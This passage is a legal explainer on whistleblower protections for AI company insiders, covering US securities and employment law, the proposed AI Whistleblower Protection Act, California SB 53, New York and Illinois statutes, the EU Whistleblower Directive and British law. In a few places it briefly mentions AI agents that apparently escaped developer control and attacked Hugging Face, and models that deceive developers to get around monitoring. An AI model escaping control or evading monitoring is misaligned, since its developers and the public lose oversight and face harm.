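Now she has described a possible fraud. The company made a specific claim to people investing in it, the claim appears to be false, and investors could reasonably care because a cyberattack might lead to lawsuits or a ban. She doesn't have to be certain, since the rule covers "possible" violations. SEC staff could compare the claim with the log without having to judge how dangerous the model is.

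Many real cases would fall between these two. If the company had promised the test only in a blog post, she could argue that investors read it too, but the link to investors would be weaker. If the company had said only that it "takes safety seriously", she would have little to prove false. If it had warned investors that it might skip tests, she would probably have no securities complaint, however dangerous the model was. Developers therefore have a legal incentive to promise investors less about safety.

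A company that lists on the stock market has to describe its business and risks in public filings, which gives insiders more statements to check. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, both listed in 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026) quotes Altman, in Spanish, as saying that OpenAI will not go public until it can "make safety claims with confidence". If OpenAI makes those claims to shareholders, its safety testers will be among the few people who know whether they are true.

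Ahead of OpenAI's listing, six Republican state attorneys general asked SEC Chair Paul Atkins to examine possible conflicts between Altman's personal investments and his duties to the company, Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* reports. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been open about those interests. The request concerned money, a much more familiar subject for the SEC than safety.

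### Complaints about misleading the public

An insider whose company has misled its customers rather than its investors can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In March 2024, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones wrote to the FTC's chair that Copilot Designer, the company's AI image generator, produced violent and sexual images, and that Microsoft had rejected his requests to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. He also objected that Microsoft was marketing the tool as suitable for everyone. Because the product was already on sale, Jones could demonstrate the problem without revealing a secret document. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that produced such images within days of his letter becoming public, which suggests that it was responding to the publicity rather than to a regulator.

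The main regulatory actions that became public in 2026 came from officials. The FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Insiders may have helped without anyone knowing. They can also do this at the SEC, which accepts anonymous tips.

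California has gone further and sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The allegations follow the same reasoning as the tester's second report, but concern statements to the public instead of investors. If the court accepts them, a California official would have reason to care about her skipped test even if no investor had heard of it. But Rule 21F-17(a) would not protect her report to that official, so she would have to rely on another law.

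## US federal law, in force and proposed

If the safety tester reports the skipped test to her manager or a state official, she needs a law that bars the company from firing her for it. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has protected specific kinds of reports in specific industries, often after a scandal. Sayidali and colleagues cite the collapse of the energy company Enron, which led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress has passed no such law for AI, so the tester has to show that a statute written for another purpose covers her report.

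### What existing statutes offer the tester

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, a breach of SEC rules, or mail, wire or bank fraud. They can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If a tester at Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, told her manager that the company had misled investors about its testing, Anthropic could not lawfully dismiss her for doing so. If she told him only that the model was dangerous, section 806 would not protect her, because she would not be reporting fraud or a breach of SEC rules. A tester at OpenAI, which was still private in December, would have trouble using section 806 even to report fraud.

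Section 806's coverage has expanded before. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the section also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. An employee of a private AI developer might therefore have a claim if the developer does work for a listed company, though she would still need to have reported fraud.

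Dodd-Frank can protect employees of private companies from retaliation, but only if they have reported a violation to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations but had not contacted the SEC when he lost his job. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not cover him.

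If the tester at OpenAI sends the SEC evidence that the company misled investors and loses her job because of it, she can sue for double back pay. If she tells only her manager and he dismisses her, writing to the SEC the next day is too late to gain that right. Yet the SEC may pay a larger award to someone who reported internally first, which encourages employees to report in the riskier order. She could avoid the risk by writing to the SEC a few hours before she tells her manager.

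Her evidence may contain trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody can hold her liable under trade-secret law for disclosing them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could show the test log to the SEC or her own lawyer, but not to METR or a newspaper. She would also have no immunity if she gave the log to a regulator as evidence of a danger that broke no law. The immunity does not stop the company from dismissing her, and it does not clearly protect her from a claim for breach of contract. Contract claims matter at a company like xAI, whose confidentiality agreement covers much more than trade secrets.

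The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. OpenAI staff who jointly objected to the threat against their vested equity would have had a good claim to its protection, because equity is part of their pay. The tester's claim is weaker. If she and two colleagues complained that managers were pressing them to approve tests nobody had run, they could argue that this was a working condition, but she could not make that argument if she warned alone that the model endangered the public. The act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors, so a senior researcher who manages a team may have no protection.

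A less familiar statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, may fit her warning best if her company has a federal contract. It protects employees of federal contractors and grantees who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so she would not need to identify a law the company had broken. She could tell Congress, an inspector general or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. But the statute exists to protect the government's dealings with its contractors, so a court might expect the danger to have some connection with the contract.

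### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

S. 1792, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would be the first federal law written for AI insiders. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. H.R. 3460 is the companion bill in the House.

The U.S. Senate text covers two kinds of "AI violation": any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI, and a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could also report an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art system by theft or other means. She would need only a reasonable belief that she was reporting one of these problems, so the bill would still protect her if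 she made an honest and reasonable mistake.

The tester's safest argument would be that her company violated federal law. If it had publicly promised the test, she could argue that skipping it deceived customers in violation of federal consumer law. If the promise was internal, she would have to rely on the danger clause and explain why an untested model posed a specific danger. The lack of testing alone might not be enough, but it would help if an earlier version had written working attack code.

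Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the company's inadequate response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. This overstates the employee's burden, because she would need only a reasonable belief on both points. But when she first tells her manager about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so she may not yet have an inadequate response to report. A strict court could therefore leave her earliest warning unprotected, even though the company could fix the problem most easily at that stage.

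The security clause would fit William Saunders's 2024 warning to the Senate that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4. It fits less well when a model escapes by itself, because the definition requires that some person could acquire the system. An employee who foresaw the escape that reached Hugging Face would probably have had to report it as a danger the company was ignoring.

The bill would protect the tester if she reported to her supervisor or to anyone working at the company who she reasonably believed could investigate or act. It would also protect her if she went to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress, or if she testified or helped with an official investigation. A memo to the board would probably count as an internal report, though a company might argue that an outside director does not work for it.

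The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation by any business that pays them. If a data worker employed by a supplier wrote to Congress about a developer's model, the supplier could not lawfully punish her. Her protection would be weaker if the developer, which does not pay her directly, asked the supplier to take her off the project.

Retaliation would include blacklisting and discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". A former employee could argue that this definition bars a developer from excluding her from a tender offer for speaking to a regulator. Congress did not write Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank with such sales in mind.

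### How an employee would enforce it

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and request a jury trial.

The Legal 500 describes the bill's time limit as six years, but that limit applies only to filing a lawsuit. Complaints to the Labor Department would follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which allows 90 days. An employee would have to complain to the department before suing, so one who relied on the six-year figure could lose her claim after 90 days.

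Even the longer limits are unclear. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the employee knew or should have known the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates. Read literally, the bill applies the earlier date, but then the ten-year limit would never matter. Congress could easily fix both problems by giving the employee a longer, clearly stated deadline for the first complaint.

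A whistleblower who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The value of double back pay depends heavily on whether it includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median engineering pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity, the share price stays flat and an engineer on that pay is out of work for two years, she loses about $1.11 million. Doubling only her salary would give her about $1.11 million, which would just replace what she lost. Doubling everything would give her about $2.23 million. If the share price had tripled, an award based on salary alone would fall far short of her loss.

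Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows an employee to recover vested equity and to count unvested equity in her losses. But courts have often treated such losses as speculative, and one recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to name equity in the bill. Of their proposed changes, this seems the most valuable to employees deciding whether to speak.

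No contract could waive these rights or force an employee into arbitration before she used them. A developer therefore could not enforce an NDA against a report the bill protects, but it could still forbid employees to speak to anyone else. If the bill had been law in 2024, Kokotajlo could have signed OpenAI's exit agreement and still warned Congress. But to keep his right to criticise the company in public, he would still have had to risk his equity by refusing to sign.

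### People and pressures the bill leaves out

Journalists and the public are not among the listed recipients. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when official routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Many federal employees already have some protection for going straight to the public, though Gitau and colleagues describe allowing employees to do so as unprecedented in the United States. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled in favour of an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on overnight flights. The AI bill takes its "substantial and specific danger" standard from the law that protected him, but it restricts who may receive a disclosure more than that law does.

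The bill would not protect an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator, so it would not settle a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR. It would also usually not protect the evaluator's own staff, because the developer whose model they test usually does not employ or pay them. If they report that the developer misrepresented their results, the developer could cut off their access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering any person or organisation that a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

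The bill also acts too late to help an employee who believes her contract and stays silent. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on terms that impede reporting, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, so that a misleading clause could be challenged without an employee first having to risk a disclosure.

Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. If they are dismissed, they may have to leave the country and lose years of progress towards permanent residence. The bill does not mention immigration. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work while their complaint is pending, because winning a case two years after moving abroad would do little to help them.

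The bill protects reports of dangers that are not illegal, but the trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If the tester had to disclose a trade secret to explain a lawful danger to a senator, the company might be unable to fire her but still try to sue her over the secret. She could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but the bill protects only "lawful" acts, and the company would reply that disclosing the secret was unlawful. Congress could prevent this argument by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

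The bill offers no reward, as The Legal 500 notes. An insider might earn one under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. The tester might have a case if her company had sold the model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the test, but not if it had sold the model only to private customers.

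A company that retaliated would not pay a fine either, and would owe only what the employee was due. Gitau and colleagues point out that a payment of $600,000 hardly matters to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They also want criminal penalties for managers who retaliate deliberately. Federal law already allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, but that law would not help an employee who had warned Congress about a danger that broke no law.

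### What employers could object to

Employers can fairly object to the definition of danger. Many safety researchers believe that advanced AI threatens everyone, so a company might worry that almost any of them could claim protection at any time. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could send a warning to a regulator and then call her dismissal retaliation. The requirement that the danger be specific addresses much of this concern. A general belief that AI could kill everyone would not qualify, while a report that a particular model had helped plan an attack might. The company could still dismiss someone for poor work, but it would need good records of its reasons.

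Confidentiality is a stronger objection. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press, which avoids much of the risk that worried Joshua Achiam at OpenAI. But an employee could still take information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill sets no rules for how their offices should handle model weights or instructions for an attack. Congress could address this by creating a secure channel for hazardous details, while still letting an employee tell any member that the danger exists.

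A small company could also object to the cost. The bill covers employers of any size and is not limited to AI developers, so a ten-person business that uses AI could face the same jury trial and double back pay as Google. Supporters could reasonably reply that small companies can build dangerous systems too, and that an employer owes nothing if it does not retaliate. But legal fees can hurt a small company even when it wins. Higher fines for large developers would put more of the pressure on the companies that pose the greatest risks.

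### The other federal proposals and state law

Three other proposals could affect AI insiders.

| Proposal | What it could change for an insider | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment 6115 to the defence bill | Protections nearly identical to those in S. 1792 | Proposed in June; Congress had not finished the defence bill |
| Great American AI Act draft | Its own whistleblower protections, alongside a three-year override of some state AI laws | Divided into separate bills after its release in June |
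| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal safety duties that could make more dangerous conduct illegal | Introduced in July; one of its authors was rewriting it |

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed the amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues saw the amendment as the protections' best chance of reaching a vote. They also said it extended the protections to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late November lawmakers were trying to attach other AI measures to the bill, including tighter controls on chip exports.

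The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, so Obernolte and Trahan divided it. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. Sayidali and colleagues considered S. 1792 the strongest proposal for whistleblowers.

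The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most capable models to disclose details about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent review. These duties could help a whistleblower even without employment provisions. A tester whose company failed to follow a testing plan required by the act could report a violation of federal law instead of trying to prove a danger. She would still need S. 1792 or a similar law to protect her job.

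The Great American AI Act draft's effect on state law could work against an AI employee. The draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on how developers build models. The preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. State rules on how people use AI would have survived, along with general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

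California protects AI whistleblowers through one of those laws, SB 53, though only for certain serious risks. Preemption might remove that protection if a court treated it as part of the state's regulation of AI development rather than as ordinary employment law. Even if the protection survived, a whistleblower would have less to report if the company no longer had to follow the state's safety rules. S. 1792 has no clause that overrides state law, but its protection for reports of illegal conduct covers only violations of federal law. An employee could lose her state protection before Congress enacts a federal one.

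By December, the proposed override had narrowed. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would preempt only state AI laws less strict than the federal rules. It would also require more safety incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. This version looks much safer for whistleblowers than the June draft, because states could keep stricter duties on companies and insiders could report violations.

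Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026. By his account, it would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the preemption language. If a final version still removed those duties, it could weaken whistleblower protection without mentioning whistleblowers, because an employee who reported a missing safety plan would no longer be reporting a violation of state law.

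### The attempt to pass S. 1792 before the end of the Congress

S. 1792 went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions because it concerns employment. Senator Grassley's office announced in 2025 that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Center for Democracy & Technology, had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. It had backing from both parties but did not receive a vote.

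In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed up the bill through unanimous consent before Congress went into recess, according to The Legal 500. The Senate can use this procedure to take a bill away from a committee, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* explains, or to pass one without a recorded vote. Any senator can block the request by objecting. The Legal 500 does not say whether anyone objected or Grassley withdrew his request, but the bill was still pending on 5 November.

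A failed request for unanimous consent is weak evidence that most senators oppose a bill. That same season, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). An AI-related bill on the energy costs of data centres also failed to pass the Senate by unanimous consent in September, though the House had approved it by 417 votes to 3 (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). It then failed in a recorded Senate vote.

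Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce S. 1792 and the FRONTIER Act, which would need new numbers and committee referrals even if their text were unchanged. The defence amendment would also expire unless Congress included it in the final defence bill and that bill became law. A sponsor could revive the amendment's text in 2027 as a separate bill or as part of the next defence bill.

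Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so Grassley's party will no longer choose the committee chairs or decide which bills reach the Senate floor in the new Congress. That won't necessarily hurt the bill, since half of its original sponsors were Democrats. Its supporters could also correct the 90-day deadline and the wording on danger when the bill is reintroduced.

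## State, European and British law

California already gives AI safety testers some of the protection that Congress is still debating, though a federal override could weaken it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets safety and transparency rules for AI developers and forbids them to punish certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of those rules.

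### Whom SB 53 covers and what they may report

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is almost certainly out of date. But SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they use, so some employees may not know whether the law covers their company.

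Inside such a company, SB 53 protects employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, harm from stolen model weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The tester's job is to look for dangerous abilities, so she very probably qualifies. It may be less clear whether her colleagues do. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a court could extend the definition to everyone who works on information security, or limit it to the safety staff who handle catastrophic risks.

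SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap, because developers often hire them to attack their models and look for weaknesses.

SB 53 protects a covered employee's disclosure if she has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's safety and transparency rules. She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The Institute for Law & AI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. Outside evaluators are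 not on the list, so SB 53 would not have protected Tomek Korbak's contact with METR as a disclosure.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
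- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition does not cover a danger to exactly 50 people, and it might not cover a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. A fall in the company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion threshold. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee who objects to a lawful military use of her company's model cannot rely on it. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the "substantial and specific danger" standard in the federal bill, which sets no minimum number of victims.

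### Whether the skipped test qualifies

A cyberattack that the untested model carries out by itself can count as a catastrophic risk, so the tester can try to show that damage above $1 billion was foreseeable. An attack in which a criminal directs the model does not count, however much damage it could do. The test that the company skipped might have shown which kind of attack she had reason to fear.

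The tester has a much easier argument if the company is a large frontier developer. SB 53 requires these companies to publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Each violation of the framework carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If the company promised in its framework to run the cyberattack test before every release, skipping the test was a violation. The tester could report it without showing that the model was dangerous, and it would not matter whether she feared an attack by the model or by a criminal.

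This is probably the most useful thing SB 53 does for whistleblowers, but its usefulness depends on what the company promised and where. A promise in a blog post is not part of the framework. The tester could still argue that the post was a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 also forbids, but the company would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If the company promised tests only "where appropriate" in its framework, she might have nothing to report. Smaller frontier developers do not have to publish a framework.

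A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The rewrite should not excuse a test the company has already skipped, but it could remove the promise to run that test on the next model.

### The internal channel, notices and remedies

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with any officer or director when a report accuses them.

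The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which would be easier if only a small safety team could use the channel. The legislature also left "reasonable" undefined, so a company might put its own lawyers in charge of the channel. An employee may use the channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed her.

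All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a permanent notice at work, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and make sure each employee acknowledges it. They may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a protected report, so a clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements could not lawfully stop the tester from writing to the attorney general.

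If a company dismisses an employee who has made a report, she can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can award her legal fees. It can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so.

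Nobody yet knows how often employees use these protections. The attorney general's first annual report on disclosures by covered employees is not due until 2027, and it will contain only anonymised totals. The disclosures are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the office to act on a danger that breaks no law. The tester therefore has another reason to report the breach of the framework as well as her fear of a cyberattack.

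### California's general whistleblower law

Employees outside the safety team can use section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which covers every industry. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a breach of the law, whether they tell a government agency, someone with authority over them or a colleague who can investigate. Since breaking a frontier AI framework is now illegal, a product engineer could report the skipped test too. She could send her report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers. But she would have no protection under this section if she reported a danger that broke no law.

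Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that an employer that retaliates owes damages and, since a change in 2020, the employee's legal fees. The employer also faces a penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee under the text that Legalfina reproduces. The maximum penalty is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Damages are a more serious threat, because a senior AI researcher can lose far more than $10,000 in pay.

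### New York

If the tester worked in New York, she could report the danger itself, even if the cyberattack would harm fewer than 50 people or a criminal would direct it. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and individual contractors, according to the text on FindLaw.

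Until 2022, New York law protected employees only if they reported health care fraud or conduct that was both illegal and dangerous (Proskauer's *New York's Whistleblower Protection Law Is Dramatically Expanded* (2021)). Courts routinely dismissed claims about illegal conduct that did not endanger the public, according to a decision from the New York State Unified Court System. An amendment then extended protection to reports of conduct that is either illegal or dangerous. Legislators mainly wanted to help people who reported offences such as tax evasion, but the amendment also helps AI employees who report a danger that no law forbids.

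The tester could tell a supervisor or a public body, including any member of Congress or of the state legislature. Unlike in California, she would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. She could skip this step if the danger were serious and imminent, if she reasonably believed that the company would conceal evidence, or if her supervisor already knew and would not act. The last exception would probably apply if a manager had cancelled the test himself.

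A researcher dismissed in retaliation for whistleblowing would have two years to sue under Section 740 and could ask for a jury. The court could order the company to take her back, compensate her for lost pay and benefits, and pay punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful. Section 740 also treats a threat to report someone to the immigration authorities as retaliation, but it gives a researcher on a visa no right to stay in the country after a dismissal.

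New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section. The original bill would have protected employees and contractors who reported AI risks, but legislators removed those clauses. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes the sponsor, Alex Bores, as explaining that existing labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct. He was largely right, since section 740 protects more people than SB 53 and has a lower threshold for danger. But New York employees still lost some protection, because section 740 does not require an anonymous internal channel or expressly ban contracts that prevent reports.

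The RAISE Act will still help them indirectly. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, requires large frontier developers to comply with their published frameworks. From January, an employee in New York who reports a skipped test will be able to cite a breach of state law as well as a danger.

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's, using the same definitions of catastrophic risk and covered employee and requiring the same anonymous channel with monthly updates. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients. It omits California's rules on legal fees, proof and temporary court orders, so an employee who suffered retaliation would have to seek a remedy under the state's general Whistleblower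 Act.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act is broader than SB 315's whistleblower section. It already protects any employee who, in good faith, tells a government agency, a supervisor or a board member about a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct and name New York as the exception, but Illinois is another.

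SB 315 adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for disclosing, in good faith, any violation of the new AI law. Unlike the earlier clauses on illegal and dangerous conduct, this sentence does not specify who may receive a report. Read literally, it would protect an employee who told a newspaper that her company had broken the AI law, which neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would do. A court might decide that legislators did not intend such broad protection, so relying on it would be risky.

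The tester could not rely on the new sentence for a skipped test until 1 January 2028, when Illinois begins requiring companies to follow a framework. SB 315 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts employees' reports from the state's freedom of information law, but refers to reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. The legislature should correct this, because an insider may not report if she thinks a competitor or a journalist could request her report.

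### The European Union's three tiers

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the Directive to breaches of that Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission said this protection would apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed some of the Act's other rules in 2026, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that 2 August remained the Act's general starting date. Before then, employees were protected only if their reports also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

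Suppose the tester worked in her company's Paris office. The Directive would give her three routes:

1. **Inside the company.** Employers with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond on its substance within three months.
2. **To an authority.** She could go to a regulator straight away, without telling the company first.
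3. **To the public.** She could go to a newspaper if she had already reported to an authority and nobody had taken appropriate action in time. She could go there directly if she reasonably believed that the public faced an imminent or manifest danger, or that an authority was unlikely to deal with the problem or would expose her to retaliation.

The third route is close to the last resort that the right-to-warn signatories wanted. The Directive sets the authority a deadline, which makes it clearer when other routes have failed, though what counts as "appropriate" action is still open to dispute.

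The Directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers, and also colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Protection for relatives would be valuable in the San Francisco area, where, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, both members of a couple often work in AI. An NDA cannot make someone liable for a disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. If her employer treats her worse after she reports, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. Compensation depends on the law of each member state.

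A report generally has to concern a breach of EU law or an attempt to defeat its purpose, so danger alone is not enough. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Releasing a model without a promised cyberattack test could well breach that duty, and a tester who reported it would not have to predict how many people would die.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Kinstellar says anyone with a professional connection to a model provider can use it. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the tool accepts any official EU language, encrypts reports and lets people answer follow-up questions anonymously. The AI Office aims to tell them within three months, or six in exceptional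 cases, what it has done.

This is separate from the AI Office's complaint tool, which is open to the general public. Complaints made through that tool can concern only AI systems that the office alone supervises (CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*). With some exceptions, these include systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model (PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*).

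Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. This makes the AI Office look like the most powerful body an employee could warn about a general-purpose model.

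A tester in California could also use the tool, but her main safeguard would be anonymity. If her employer found out, she might have no protection, because the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the recipients of protected disclosures.

### Britain

In Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who blow the whistle, including agency staff and some contractors. They must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of a legal duty, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and attempts to conceal them. They do not need to identify a broken law or show that dozens of people could die.

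The danger must already be happening or be "likely" to happen. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted the same word in the clause on legal duties as "more probable than not". If tribunals apply that reading to AI, the clause on danger might not protect a researcher who sees a 10% chance of disaster. Reporting a breach of a legal duty would be safer for her, but Britain has no equivalent of SB 53 that would make skipping a test illegal.

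A worker can report to her employer, or to a lawyer when seeking legal advice. She can also report to a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body on an official list, if the matter is within that body's remit and she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about personal data, and the Health and Safety Executive can receive some reports about dangers from work activities. In 2025 the list had no entry for frontier AI safety and did not include the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Members of Parliament were on the list, but could receive reports only on subjects assigned to another prescribed person.

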